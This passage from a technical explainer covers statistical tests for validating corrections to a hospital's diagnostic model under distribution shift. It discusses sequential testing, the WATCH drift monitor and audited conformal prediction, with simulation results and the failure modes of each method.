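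A total below 0.05 counts against the correction. If the corrected risks were exactly right, the chance of the total ever falling that low would be at most 5%. With both limits, the procedure is the sequential probability ratio test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. A total that stays between the limits is inconclusive. The correction may be no better, or there may be too few labels to show that it is better.

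The hospital can use test results and earlier diagnoses to choose which patients to diagnose next without raising the false alarm rate. Under label shift, each patient who tested positive adds an average of 0.193 to the log of the total, and each who tested negative adds an average of 0.115. Diagnosing only patients who tested positive would therefore take about 16 patients, but would provide no evidence about the corrected risk after a negative test.

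The same calculation can be used to check input weighting if weighting changes the model's predictions. With the two-result test, the predictions stay the same, so every factor is 1. In the referral example, weighting raised the single predicted risk from 0.35 to 0.60, which gives factors of 1.71 for an ill patient and 0.62 for a healthy one. The true rate was 0.30, so the total would typically fall below 0.05 after about 17 patients.

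### Where the correction comes from

Choi requires the practitioner to fix the class weights before the test. The weights can come from a disease registry, expert knowledge or an estimator such as BBSE, but any data used to estimate them must be separate from the cases in the test.

A correction from outside knowledge helps most when labels are scarce. Choi simulated a numerical outcome and compared three sets of predictions by average log loss on new cases (lower is better). With ten labelled target cases, the loss was 1.79 without correction, 1.65 with a correction estimated from those ten cases, and 1.59 with one fixed in advance. The fixed correction used the true weights, so a hospital could hope for 1.59 only with perfect outside knowledge.

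A hospital that cannot decide between two corrections, such as doubling the odds and quadrupling them, can keep a running total for each and average the totals. If the average passes 20, the evidence supports the pair as a whole, but not the better-performing correction on its own. To accept one particular correction, the hospital should require that correction's total to pass 40. Under label shift, this takes about five more patients than testing only the fourfold correction.

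### False alarms in the experiments

The model in Choi's simulations was a Gaussian process, a flexible regression method that predicts a mean and a variance for each case. When the uncorrected model was right, the total passed 20 within 200 cases in 3.25% of 2,000 runs. The rate is below 5% because the total usually overshoots the threshold instead of hitting it exactly. When the outcomes had shifted by one standard deviation, the total passed 20 within 50 cases in 96.3% of runs. A test designed for exactly 50 cases detected the shift in 99.3% of runs, so being able to check early reduced power only slightly.

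The guarantee fails if the uncorrected model's probabilities were wrong to begin with. When the outcomes had twice the variance the model predicted, the false alarm rate rose to 36.45%, and with four times the variance it was 90.65%. A hospital should therefore check the model's calibration on held-out source patients before it starts the test.

Wrong weights are less of a problem for the false alarm rate, because the factors still average 1 when the uncorrected model is right, as long as the practitioner fixes the weights in advance. In these simulations, misjudging the size of the shift made the test less likely to pass when a shift was present.

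### How a wrong correction can pass

Choi also tested corrections of the wrong size, this time with a shift in the average outcome. Each row summarizes 5,000 runs of up to 200 cases.

| Correction | Runs that passed | Median number of cases, among runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true shift | 100% | 23 |
| Exactly the true shift | 100% | 16 |
| Twice the true shift | 81.8% | 16 |
| Same correction as in the second row, but no true shift | 3.4% | 15 |

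A correction of half the true size should pass because it predicts better than no correction. The third row is more troubling because a correction of twice the true size passed in more than four runs out of five, even though it overshoots by as much as the uncorrected model undershoots and so is no better on average. The total had no upward trend in those runs, but random fluctuations will eventually carry it past 20 if the test continues long enough. The 5% limit does not apply here because it assumes that the uncorrected model is right, and in this case both versions are equally wrong.

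The limit does hold under some other shifts. When prior adjustment raises the odds of illness, the limit holds if no patient's true risk is higher than the uncorrected model predicts. The mixed shift in the running example, where the risk after a positive test fell to 0.30, meets this condition.

Prior adjustment can also pass when the test has changed. After either test result, the factor for an ill patient is four times the factor for a healthy one, so the total depends on how many patients are ill and how many test positive, but not on which of them are ill. If the test now misses much more disease, the true risks might be 0.50 after a positive test and 0.40 after a negative one. Prior adjustment would then typically pass after about 35 patients, although it wrongly raises the risk after a positive test to 0.80. Its excess Brier score would be 0.065, which is worse than the uncorrected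 model's 0.058. The log score still ranks prior adjustment higher because it heavily penalises the uncorrected model for giving ill patients who test negative a risk of only 0.059.

Separate totals for positive and negative patients would expose the problem, because the total for positives would fall. The hospital can also keep scoring both versions after the correction passes. About 20 patients can be enough to reject the original model's exact risks, but the hospital needs the 125 or so calculated earlier to show that the correction has a better average Brier score without assuming that either version is right.

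A pass also doesn't show what caused the shift. Choi considers a correction that keeps the predicted average and multiplies the predicted variance by 1.8. Its total tends to grow if the actual average has moved by more than about 0.57 standard deviations, even if the actual variance is unchanged.

Suppose the hospital would replace its software only if the odds of illness had more than doubled. It can put the risks for doubled odds, 0.67 and 0.11, in the denominator instead of the original risks. The factors become 1.2 and 0.6 after a positive test and 1.8 and 0.9 after a negative one. The false alarm rate is at most 5% if no patient's odds have more than doubled, but under label shift the test needs about 78 patients instead of 20.

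### Late and selective labels

The guarantee assumes that, once we know the inputs and the earlier cases, whether a patient enters the total does not depend on the outcome. Diagnoses often violate this assumption. Doctors may confirm an illness within a day but need weeks of follow-up to rule it out, so the first labels come mostly from ill patients.

Suppose the true shift is covariate shift, and every ill patient has a diagnosis but three quarters of the healthy ones are still waiting for theirs. The log of the total would rise by about 0.17 per labelled patient, faster than if label shift were true and all the labels had arrived. The hospital would soon accept a correction that makes its predictions worse. It can avoid this by choosing which patients to include when they are tested, and adding each week's patients only after all of that week's diagnoses are complete. Waiting does not help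 if doctors never order a definitive diagnosis for patients who look well.

### Monitoring that adapts to covariate shift

A correction that passes a check against labelled target cases may fail later. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, present a monitoring method that adapts to mild covariate shift and raises an alarm when the adaptation no longer works. The method needs a continuing supply of labels.

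WATCH measures how unusual each new case is, for example by the absolute error of the model's prediction. It then works as follows:

1. Compute the share of earlier calibration cases with larger errors, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.
2. Bet against that even spread, and multiply a running total by the result of each bet. As in Choi's test, the total rarely becomes large unless something has changed.
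3. Run a second total on the inputs alone. When it detects a shift, start to estimate input weights and apply them to the calibration cases.
4. Raise an alarm if the main total passes its threshold despite the weights.

Under covariate shift with accurate weights, the weighted shares are again evenly spread, so the main total stays low. An alarm means that p(y|x) has changed or that the weights are wrong. The false alarm guarantee assumes that a new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. The first version omitted this assumption, and a later revision added it. Prinster and colleagues note that it holds in the covariate shift setting they test.

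One test of the WATCH monitor used medical spending records, with a harmless covariate shift introduced after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. The unweighted version of the monitor raised an unnecessary alarm, while WATCH raised no alarm and narrowed the intervals. With photographs, WATCH tolerated mild and moderate changes in brightness but raised an alarm when the change was severe and affected 70% of the images.

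They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful change in p(y|x), and compared the results with those of methods by Podkopaev and Ramdas that track how often the prediction intervals miss. In the first two columns of results, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%. The last two columns use a weaker guarantee, an average of 20,000 cases before a false alarm.

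| Data | WATCH, strict guarantee | Tracking misses, strict guarantee | WATCH, weaker guarantee | Tracking misses, weaker guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast under the strict guarantee, but its advantage was much smaller under the weaker guarantee and disappeared for bicycle rentals. The monitor without weights was about as fast as WATCH, so the benefit of the weights is avoiding needless alarms.

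Prinster and colleagues use the two totals to diagnose the cause. If only the main total raises an alarm, they infer concept shift. If the inputs have changed as well, they infer a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to handle. This worked in their experiments, which created one kind of shift at a time, but the diagnosis can be wrong when p(x) and p(y|x) change together. Label shift in the running example changes both, so WATCH would indicate extreme covariate shift, although the input weights are only 1.56 and 0.74.

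If the hospital used the absolute error, it would miss the mixed shift in that example entirely. The model predicts a risk of 0.50 after a positive test, so its absolute error is 0.50 whether the patient is ill or healthy. The true risk for these patients could fall to 0.30 without changing the distribution of absolute errors. A signed error, positive for ill patients and negative for healthy ones, would reveal the change.

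### When no shift model is credible

A hospital may have some labelled target patients but no reason to assume label shift, covariate shift or any structured mixture. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to learn where the old model fails. Its method produces prediction sets, the lists of plausible labels discussed earlier, without changing the old model.

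The hospital randomly splits its labelled target patients into two parts. For each patient in the first part, it records whether the old model's prediction was correct, then trains a second model, the audit model, to predict this from the inputs and the old model's confidence. With two classes, the audit model's output can be converted directly into a risk. If the old model predicts "ill" and the audit model gives that prediction a 30% chance of being right, the estimated risk of illness is 30%.

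The second part determines how long the lists must be. The hospital scores how badly the estimated risks fit each patient's true label. For each future patient, it then lists every label whose score is below a cut-off. For 90% coverage with 100 patients in this part, the cut-off is the 91st smallest score. The lists include the true label at least 90% of the time on average, whatever the type of shift, provided future patients come from the same population as the labelled ones.

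In the running example, with positive tests counted as predictions of illness, the audit model would estimate the new risk of illness after each test result. It would approach the right answer under any of the three explanations. But under label shift, if the first part contained 50 patients who tested positive, the estimated risk after a positive test would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so prior adjustment with the right prevalence from a registry could still be more accurate.

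Lists based on the old model also achieve 90% coverage on average when the hospital sets their cut-off with target labels, but they can still miss far too often for the patients whom the old model handles badly. Zhou and colleagues tested this on simulated data with five classes, where 10% of the target cases had shifted, and on tumour images, where 10% came from a different hospital. They used 200 to 5,000 labelled cases for the simulations and up to 2,000 for the images. The audited lists covered the difficult cases better than lists from the old model and remained short on average. Retraining the model on the target labels also improved coverage of difficult cases in the simulations, but it produced longer lists, especially when there were few labels.

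In these main experiments, 90% of the target cases still resembled the source. A new scanner that alters every image would leave fewer familiar cases on which the old model remains reliable. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that a good audit model is hard to train from very few labels, and that splitting the labelled cases makes this harder. The coverage guarantee holds even with a poor audit model, but the lists may then be long or miss too often for the patients the audit should protect.
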